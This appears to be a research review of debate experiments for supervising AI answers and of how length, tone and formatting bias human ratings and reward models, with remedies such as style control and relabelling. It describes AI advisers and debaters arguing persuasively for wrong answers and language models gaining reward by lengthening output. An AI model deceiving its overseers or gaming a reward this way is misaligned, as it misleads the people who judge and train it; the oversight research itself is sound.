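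Judges who saw the excerpts were right 72% to 74% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 68% to 72% of the time, and those who saw only the story were right 62.5% to 70% of the time. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about equally well with or without arguments.

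Longer arguments were slightly more persuasive in the first experiment. Every ten extra words raised the share of judges choosing the answer an argument supported by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with judges who saw only the story. Arguments for right and wrong answers didn't differ significantly in length, so length didn't indicate which answer was right, although a longer argument may have made a better case.

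Afterwards, 91 judges described their strategies: 51 said they had used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them, and 19 gave unclear answers. Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who reported reading the arguments and those who reported ignoring them. But this doesn't show whether the reports were true, because arguments could have swayed a judge towards right and wrong answers equally often. A better check would be whether the judges who said they had ignored the arguments also chose the answer with the longer argument more often.

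### Debate against a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports better results from longer debates. The study recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debating team. Judges never saw the story the debate was about, only the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. In each round, the judge wrote comments, gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

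Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with a single adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of single-adviser sessions. The difference between these two figures was not significant.

The scoring encouraged judges to report their confidence honestly:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued

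A judge who assigns 60% probability to the wrong answer scores about −1.3, and one who assigns it 99% scores about −6.6, not counting the penalty for continuing. Judges' final confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 with a human adviser. In debates, they tended to be underconfident when less than 90% sure and overconfident above that. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

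However, a judge can be well calibrated without knowing which cues drive her verdicts. She may know that she is right about 80% of the time but not whether she usually decides based on evidence or tone.

The judges' comments during debates are more informative. In one debate about why a Russian spy had sold arms to some Cubans, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of only 30%, saying that the debater defending it hadn't mentioned arms. When the debater pointed out that his first quotation mentioned "a cache of small arms", the judge admitted the mistake and raised the probability to 60%. The judge's comment was wrong about the debate, but it may have accurately described the judge's thinking. The debater had also supplied new quotations, so we can't be sure that correcting the mistake caused the increase.

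Michael and colleagues chose this example because the debate succeeded where consulting a single adviser had failed. When another judge faced the same question with a dishonest adviser, the judge suspected that the adviser was hiding evidence but still assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer. The adviser had left out a passage in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car.

The researchers also read every session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong. A session could have several labels, and the table shows some of them.

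| Problem | Wrong verdicts in debates | Wrong verdicts with one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge relied on the honest side's superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
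| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

Style seems to be a minor cause of error, but these percentages come from only about 24 debates and 25 sessions with an adviser. The researchers labelled only wrong verdicts, so the table leaves out judges who reached the right answer because the honest debater sounded better. They also could label only what they noticed in the transcripts.

The researchers had removed some cues in advance. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so judges saw neither side's latest speech until both were ready. The two sides also wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither could frame the question first. These precautions make the debates fairer, but they leave open whether judges would have known that delays or speaking order had influenced them.

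Judges also explained each verdict in a questionnaire, but only after learning the right answer, which may have changed how they remembered their reasoning. In the same questionnaire, debaters rated whether the judge had decided for the right reasons, and judges rated how sound their own reasoning had been. Comparing those ratings could show whether judges knew something about their reasoning that the debaters couldn't see.

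When participants discussed completed sessions as a group, they advised one another not to believe a debater just because he engaged with the judge's questions. They had recognised a misleading cue, but they may have found it by comparing verdicts with the right answers rather than by introspection.

### More persuasive debaters

AI debaters did better a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then selected the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single AI adviser and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

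The finding in the paper's title comes from AI judges. They became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive. The experiment with human judges compared debate with other formats, and did not test whether more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

Human judges were again underconfident in debates. Overall, 88% of their verdicts were right. They were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. The remaining verdicts must therefore have been right about 77% of the time, although the judges were less than 75% sure of them.

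Khan and colleagues found that an answer's position on the screen had little effect on human judges in debates, but a notably larger effect when they saw only the question and answers. This resembles the stockings experiment, in which shoppers had no real difference to judge by. The study can't show whether length influenced people, because each debater's arguments were limited to 150 words after AI judges were found to favour longer ones.

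The researchers cut an initial group of 30 judges to 21, based on how well the judges agreed with one another and how good their written explanations were. They also read the explanations to find out why verdicts had been wrong. In debates, the most common cause was a weak case from the side defending the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations.

Both uses assume that judges' explanations are informative. In Wu's experiment with swapped AI answers, raters wrote plausible justifications for answers they had rejected, which is some reason for caution. Good explanations may still be a sign of careful reading, even if they don't always show what decided a verdict.

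### AI explanations and AI assistance

An AI's arguments can also influence raters who aren't judging a debate. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. Raters saw an argument by GPT-4o for the answer, one against it, or both. The researchers compared these ratings with ones from an earlier study without arguments.

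Arguments against the correct answers lowered those answers' average ratings by 1.39 points on one set of questions and 1.08 on another. One question was what Riley needed to do before covering their arms with a blanket. After an argument from GPT-4o that Riley must already have had the blanket, the average rating for "get a blanket from the closet" fell by 3.2 points. The length of an argument was almost unrelated to how far ratings moved.

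Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it. The new raters may also have used the ends of the scale less than those in the earlier study, which would move the ratings of both kinds of answer towards the middle. That can't be the whole explanation, because arguments against wrong answers lowered their already low ratings further.

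The researchers told raters to take the arguments into account, so raters presumably knew that the arguments might influence them. But the researchers didn't ask raters how much the arguments had influenced them. The researchers suggest that people may be less likely to notice AI influence on common-sense questions, but the study didn't test this.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came closer to asking this question. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure.

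| Help from the AI | Raters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% |
| Two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not | 64.9% |

The two opposing reports amounted to a one-round debate. Accuracy with the reports did not differ significantly from accuracy without help, but it was significantly lower than accuracy with quotations. The researchers suspect that some raters ignored the reports because they were so long.

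When raters saw a single report with the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better if the AI was right and worse if it was wrong, even though the researchers had warned them that it could be mistaken. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't prevent the harm from wrong verdicts. The opposing reports did, but they didn't help raters when the AI's preferred verdict was right.

In three of these studies, evidence worked at least as well without arguments. The DeepMind raters did best with quotations alone, and the judges in the first QuALITY experiment did best with excerpts and no arguments. The AI judges tested by Khan and colleagues were also more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments.

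Jain and colleagues asked raters how confident they were and how helpful the AI had been, and gave them space to comment. They left the confidence ratings out of their analysis and didn't report the helpfulness ratings or comments. Raters who call an AI unhelpful aren't necessarily saying that it had no influence, but the researchers could check whether those who chose "not at all helpful" still made more mistakes when the AI's verdict was wrong. If they did, the AI had influenced them more than they realised.

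### Errors that an opponent can and cannot correct

Supporters of debate can argue that judges don't need self-insight, because an opponent has every reason to expose a misleading argument. The judge who overlooked the reference to arms didn't have to discover the mistake alone. An opponent can also neutralise a cue without mentioning it. Suppose that

chance of a right verdict = 1 / (1 + e^−(E + C))

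where E is the advantage that the evidence gives the right answer and C is the advantage that other cues give it. If both debaters sound equally confident, tone adds nothing to C, even if it sways the judge strongly and she has no idea that it does.

The opposing argument is that some cues favour the same side for every judge. If the wrong answer fits what people already expect, C is negative for all of them. With invented values of 0.5 for E and −1 for C, each judge has a 38% chance of being right, and a majority vote among three judges deciding independently would be right only 32% of the time. Adding more judges lowers the accuracy further. The judges may all sincerely say that they decided on the evidence.

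A debater could try to reduce C by telling the judge that an answer merely sounds familiar. But the debater would have to guess which cue was influencing the judge, and the judge would have to believe the warning and correct for the cue. Even that may not be enough, since banners warning about flattery made people slightly more sceptical of an AI without reliably reducing its influence. Debaters are also trying to win, so they may copy a tone they find effective instead of pointing it out to the judge.

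In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges' false intuitions contributed to 29% of the wrong verdicts, even though an opposing debater could challenge those intuitions. The judges had almost no opinion beforehand, and the researchers list strong prior beliefs as an open problem.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with strong opinions about COVID-19, either mainstream or sceptical. They assessed factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. Debate led to more accurate verdicts in both groups, but it helped mainstream judges more. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a single adviser and 9.9% with a debate.

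A debater may also be unable to show where an argument fails. In earlier debates about physics, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. The judge might then decide by how coherent the argument seemed. Michael and colleagues did not find this a significant problem in their debates, where quotations from the story could settle many disputes.

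In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides, so the debaters couldn't respond to the judge's final reasoning. The researchers propose requiring another round in these cases. The extra round would help most when judges can state their real reasons.

None of these experiments varied a debater's delivery and then asked human judges whether it had affected them. Researchers could rewrite one randomly chosen side's speeches in a more confident tone, without changing the claims or quotations. They could let debaters reply to each other in only some of the debates, and ask judges after each verdict how much tone had mattered. If replies removed the effect of tone even among judges who denied being influenced by it, the opponent's replies would have made up for those judges' lack of self-insight. If the effect remained, developers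 would need another way to detect it, because these judges wouldn't report it.

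## What unreported cues do to reward models, and attempts to correct for them

A reward model learns only from which answers won, so it can pick up the effect of a cue that no rater has ever mentioned. Suppose the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(q + bℓ))

where q is A's lead in quality, ℓ is how much longer A is than B, and b is how strongly length influences the rater. Let A be better by 0.5, and let B be two units longer, so that ℓ is −2. If length has no influence, A wins 62% of the time. If b is 0.4, q + bℓ becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, and A wins only 43% of the time. The better answer now usually loses.

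The reward model uses the same formula, with r(A) − r(B) in place of q + bℓ. The scores that best fit the labels are therefore

r = quality + 0.4 × length

and a reward model that ignored length would predict the labels less well. Developers then train a language model to produce answers with high scores. Five extra units of length earn it 2 points, as much as an improvement of 2 in quality, and length is usually much easier to add.

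The result is the same whether or not raters know about b. Hiring more raters doesn't remove the bias. If raters differ in how much length sways them, the reward model learns something close to their average. Random differences around zero would cancel out, but if the average is 0.4, ten times as many labels will only give a more precise estimate of 0.4. Raters' self-knowledge matters when a developer wants to remove the length term, because some remedies rely on raters to correct themselves.

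### Longer outputs after training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in models that are small and old by today's standards. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train a seven-billion-parameter language model. They then grouped outputs of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group could not have come from longer outputs.

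| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human annotators | Upvotes on a website | Generated automatically |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average output before and after training, in tokens | 100 and 230 | 203 and 257 | 59 and 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

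WebGPT's annotators only slightly preferred longer answers, yet the trained model more than doubled the length of its output, and almost all of its gain in reward came from the added length. The Stack model started out close to the length limit, so it had less to gain from writing more.

Singhal and colleagues traced part of the length bias to how reward models learn. The models had low confidence on most pairs, and their high-confidence predictions tended to favour the longer answer, even when it was the wrong choice. Length is easier to detect than quality, so a slight preference for length in the labels can become a strong one in the model.

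The researchers also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the learned reward. AI judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight outputs from the original model, the answers were even longer than the length-trained ones but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a penalty for straying too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target by being more descriptive. Training for length may therefore have added some useful detail.

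These experiments don't show whether WebGPT's annotators knew that length attracted them.

### Preferences that the labels don't explain

A reward model can also favour a cue that raters don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that crowdworkers usually rejected artificially lengthened answers. They looked for the source of reward models' biases in 2,500 of the pairs used to train them. When only one answer in a pair had lists or similar formatting, it won 65.5% of the time. On the researchers' test pairs, reward models and people both chose the formatted answer even more often.

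The counts that Bharadwaj and colleagues published imply that the longer answer won only about 46% of the time in the training sample. On the test pairs, the correlation between extra length and people's choices was −0.09, but for the reward models it was 0.67. The researchers describe reward models as magnifying subtle patterns in the data. That description fits structure much better than length, because the models favored longer answers while the training data slightly favored shorter ones.

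The models may have learned to reward something that often comes with length, or they may have responded to the extra claims that the rewriting introduced. Either way, a developer would be wrong to conclude from the models' higher scores for long answers that raters had an unconscious bias, because the raters' labels don't show one.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu, who ran the experiment on swapped choices, also tested how much wrong labels harm reward models. Wu took 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset, randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 50% of them, and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and a version of Google's Gemma (2 billion). The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between a reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers in 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

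The margin halved when about 16% of DeBERTa's labels and about 33% of Gemma's were wrong. Accuracy hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice. But the model picked a different winner than before in 11% of the test pairs. About 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

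Some loss of margin is desirable in a reward model. Suppose raters prefer one answer to another by nine to one. If about 19% of the labels are swapped at random, the split in the data becomes three to one, and the score gap that fits it is exactly half as large. The model then predicts the preference with less confidence but still ranks the two answers correctly.

Wu also had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to the same prompt, and scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the picks improved on a random choice. At 50% they didn't improve on it at all, as expected, because labels swapped half the time contain no information about quality. More worryingly, every corrupted model scored its own picks higher as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks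 were steadily improving.

Preference datasets can contain large labelling errors. Wu cites a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data months after release.

### Random errors and shared bias

Random swaps are a poor stand-in for a cue that influences most raters. If a fraction s of the labels is swapped at random, and raters really prefer A with probability p, then A's share of the labels is

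(1 − s)p + s(1 − p)

For the pair at the start of this section, A's share of the labels, p, is 62% without any influence of length. Randomly swapping 30% of the labels lowers it to 55%, so with enough labels the developer will still find that A wins. The length bias lowers it to 43%, so collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong winner. Random swaps would have to affect about 80% of the labels to lower A's share that far.

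A shared bias also changes the outcome mainly in close calls. In the example, B's extra length is worth 0.8, so it reverses the majority only when A leads in quality by less than that. Wu's results suggest that errors on these pairs do the most harm. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins almost eliminated the reward signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is surprising, since one might expect a wrong label to mislead most where the right answer is clear. Wu attributes it to close calls contributing a disproportionate share of what a reward model learns.

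Even these targeted swaps weren't tied to a particular cue. If every swap had favoured the longer answer, the reward model could have learned a consistent rule from the errors. Developers therefore can't use the 16% and 33% thresholds to judge how much shared length bias is safe.

Wu reports that the corrupted models relied more on length, but the main comparison is misleading. It sets a correlation of 0.16 between length and reward for the clean model beside one of 0.39 for the model with half its labels swapped. The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The paper's appendix gives the Pearson figures for every condition:

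| Labels swapped | Pearson correlation between length and reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.15 |

The correlation between reward scores and length, measured the same way throughout, rose as the share of wrong labels increased to 30%, then fell back to its starting level. Wu attributes the fall to scores shrinking towards zero. But shrinking all the scores by the same factor leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, so something else must also have happened.

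The Spearman figure shows that this model tended to rank long answers higher, even though labels swapped half the time can't teach that preference. The preference must have come from the network or its training, which is another reason not to treat a reward model's preferences as a record of what raters like.

### Instructions and warnings

The cheapest remedy is to tell raters to ignore length, tone or flattery. This asks a lot of their self-knowledge. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson, who was Nisbett's co-author, and Nancy Brekke set out what people need in order to correct a bias in their own judgment. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions. People must:

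- be aware that the bias has occurred
- be motivated to correct it
- know its direction and size
- have enough control over their response to correct it

A rater who has read the guidelines may know that people tend to favor long answers, and may want to resist this, but she is unlikely to know how large the effect is. In the example, she should take 0.8 off B's appeal. If she takes off 0.4, A wins 52% of the time instead of the 62% that its quality deserves. If she takes off 1.6, A wins 79% of the time, and the reward model will learn that short answers are better than they are.

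In a study of 408 students, Wilson and colleagues tested whether warnings could stop a number from biasing estimates. Students copied down a high ID number, judged whether it was larger or smaller than the number of physicians in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of physicians. Those who saw no ID number gave an average estimate of 219. None of the seven warnings, which differed in content or timing, removed the effect. Three groups were told before the comparison that large numbers push estimates up, and their averages were still between 487 and 539. Another group was told about the effect only after giving an estimate, and could then revise it. They lowered their average from 745, but not enough to remove the effect.

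The warnings changed what students believed about other people more than what they believed about themselves. On average, students said the number had barely affected their own estimates but had affected other people's more. Those who reported no effect on themselves still gave an average estimate of 365, well above the 219 given by students who had seen no number. In another experiment, the researchers offered dinner for two as a prize for accuracy, but this didn't reduce the effect either, which suggests that it wasn't due to a lack of motivation.

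An arbitrary number is an unusually unhelpful cue, and raters can at least see which of two answers is longer. According to Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey of earlier experiments, quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, making people aware of a bias removed it in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all. A developer would therefore have to test a warning about length before relying on it, and the weak results for banners about flattery are a reason to expect little from one.

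### Training raters and rewording the question

Teaching people a method of judging may work better than telling them what to ignore, because they don't have to detect a bias and subtract it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game instead of AI text. People compared pairs of routes that a delivery vehicle had taken across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for coins and for reaching its goal. People can judge a route by the points it earned or by how far it fell short of the best decisions available. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal can do well on the first criterion and badly on the second.

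In one experiment, the researchers showed people each route's score on one of the criteria, without telling them to use it. People's choices moved towards whichever criterion they saw. In another, people learned to calculate one of the scores and practiced with feedback. Their choices also moved towards the criterion they had learned, although each group had only ten people.

When people learned a criterion in the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game, only the simpler criterion, adding up points, carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder one tired people out. Closer agreement with the criterion also didn't guarantee a better reward model. In the delivery game, reward models learned from the choices of people trained to add up points performed comparatively poorly.

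The researchers also tried changing only the question people answered about each pair. This is much cheaper than training, but it had significant effects for only some criteria and settings.

All of these criteria had a correct value that people could calculate, but nobody can calculate how helpful an answer about grief is, so training raters on such questions would have to rely on examples and discussion. A trained rater might apply the right criterion and still find the longer answer more helpful because it is longer.

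### Rubrics and required reasons

With a rubric, raters score named attributes and the developer decides how much each one counts, so raters no longer need to know their own weights. But they still need to keep length and tone out of each score, which requires knowing what shapes their impressions. If a confident tone makes an answer seem accurate, as it apparently did for the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, a developer who puts all the weight on accuracy will also reward tone. Such cues have less influence when raters answer narrow questions they can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the source.

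Rubrics can also miss qualities that people are right to value. In JudgmentBench, the experts' criteria may have left out strengths that lawyers recognised when they chose between two pieces of work. A developer who switched to such a rubric would remove any bias towards length but would also stop rewarding those strengths.

Requiring raters to give reasons is a weaker remedy. Writing a reason may slow raters down, and a reason that fits neither answer suggests a careless label. But raters can't report an influence they don't know about, and Wu's participants wrote plausible reasons for answers they had rejected. Filtering labels by the quality of the reasons would favour raters who write well, who aren't necessarily the ones least affected by length. Writing a reason also takes raters longer than clicking a label.

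### Showing raters their captured weights

A developer could instead tell each rater how much length has been affecting her choices, and in which direction. This is the information people find hardest to get by introspection. The rater could then say whether she objects to this influence. If she thinks the longer answers deserved to win, the developer learns that she endorses the preference, which a warning would not have revealed.

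It is hard to measure one person's weight accurately enough. If a rater with b at 0.4 compared pairs of answers that were identical except that one was a unit longer, she would choose the longer one 60% of the time. After 25 pairs, the margin of error on that percentage would be about 20 points, so the developer couldn't tell her from someone with no bias. After 100 pairs, it would still be about 10 points. Ordinary annotation is less informative, because the answers differ in many ways at once. In PRISM, each person gave too few scores for a reliable estimate.

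Feedback based on such estimates would often be wrong, and raters who trusted it would correct for biases they didn't have. It would be safer to give feedback only to people who have rated many answers, or to tell a whole group how much weight its members give to length on average. But a group average would mislead the raters who already prefer shorter answers.

### Statistical control for style

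Developers can also leave the raters alone and adjust the results. LMArena's style control, introduced in 2024, does this for a public leaderboard. In simplified form, the chance that model X beats model Y in a vote is

1 / (1 + e^−(strength of X − strength of Y + c × difference in style))

where style covers length and formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. The votes determine c, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone. Voters don't have to know, or admit, that style affects them. The adjustment costs almost nothing, because it uses votes that people have already cast.

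The method's weakness is that it removes the entire effect of style. Suppose X and Y are otherwise equally strong, but X's answers are two units longer and c is 0.4. X will win 69% of the votes, but the two will be tied under style control. If half of X's advantage came from detail that users wanted, a fair ranking would have X winning 60% of the time. Researchers can't tell from the votes how much of the advantage came from such detail.

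A developer could adjust a reward model the same way, by including a length term in training and dropping it when scoring new answers. This corrects only for the cues someone thought to measure. Methods that search for cues automatically, such as the one from Movva and colleagues, can find more.

### Balancing the data and matching pairs

Another approach is to change the training data so that length no longer predicts the winner. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Some loss was inevitable because the test labels also favoured longer answers. On RLCD, balancing hardly affected the correlation. Balancing worked best on Stack, where the language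 model's answers shrank from 257 to 148 tokens and AI judges preferred them to those from the usual training method 57% of the time.

A simpler method did better on accuracy. It added training pairs in which a rejected answer to the right question was ranked above a good answer to a different question. This taught the reward model to check relevance. On WebGPT, it halved the correlation with length and raised accuracy by a point.

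Matched pairs separate length from content more directly. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. They had an AI model rewrite the answers. Some versions kept the meaning but changed the length, and others kept the length but lost or altered information. They counted an original pair as biased if a reward model usually reversed its choice when only the length changed, which happened for about 47% of pairs. They then trained reward models on the rewritten pairs, with the shortened version of the longer answer as the loser.

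Kim and colleagues tested the retrained reward model on votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model agreed with those people only 24.9% of the time, and the retrained one 49.3%. Retraining had removed a strong bias towards length, but the new model still did no better than guessing on these pairs. They also report that general performance didn't suffer, but the evidence for this is weak, because both models scored about 50% on the benchmark, the same as guessing would.

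The effect on the language model was more impressive. Its answers became 45% shorter on average, and its win rate against a reference model, as judged by an AI, rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. The method required about 945,000 rewritten pairs, which a large developer could produce without raters.

However, the method can overrule raters. The original labels came from several sources, and labels of this kind may come from people or from AI judges. If a person had preferred the longer answer, the method could reverse that judgment just because a reward model's preference changed. Kim and colleagues didn't ask people whether their preferences would have changed too. Wu's noise experiment suggests that a reward model's preference for longer answers may not come from the raters.

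Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human judgments, which shows when this kind of correction goes too far. They added training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to be longer, vaguer or fuller of jargon. After training against all three features together, reward models chose the longer version 45.2% of the time instead of 60.1%, which was closer to people's 33.7%. They chose the version with more jargon just over 23% of the time instead of 47.5%, compared with 21% for people. Scores on a general benchmark dropped by only about 0.9%.

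Training reward models against structured layouts, by contrast, raised their disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had already been choosing these layouts about as often as people did. People preferred lists when shown otherwise similar answers, even though lists had looked like a superficial cue.

### Changing the labels

The most forceful remedy is to reverse labels that the developer considers wrong. Movva and colleagues took LMArena votes in which people had rejected a refusal, often in favour of unsafe content, flipped up to 1,000 of the clearest cases, and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. This is a gain of 37 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 37%. The model showed no significant loss in other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions.

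Flipping these votes also moved 16 of the 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of the time, so the choice of which votes to count can affect ratings as much as a real difference between models.

The voters probably knew that they were choosing against a model because it wouldn't give them an answer. By relabelling their votes, the developer is overriding a preference that many of them would defend, on the grounds that a model shouldn't satisfy it. That may be the right decision, but better self-knowledge among raters wouldn't remove the need for it.

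When raters disagree on harmless matters of taste, a developer can model each person's preference instead of choosing one for everyone. Movva and colleagues used up to 16 conversations from each frequent rater to estimate how much that person favored paragraphs over lists. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by only 1.1% at most, but it adjusted a single cue and left political preferences unchanged.

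Raters could also help decide which influences to keep. A developer who has found that length sways votes could show people a long and a short version of the same answer, explain that both contain the same facts, and ask which one the model should give. This is easier than identifying what caused an earlier choice, because people only have to say what they want. The developer would still need to check their answers against what they choose in practice, since someone who asks for brevity may keep picking the longer version.
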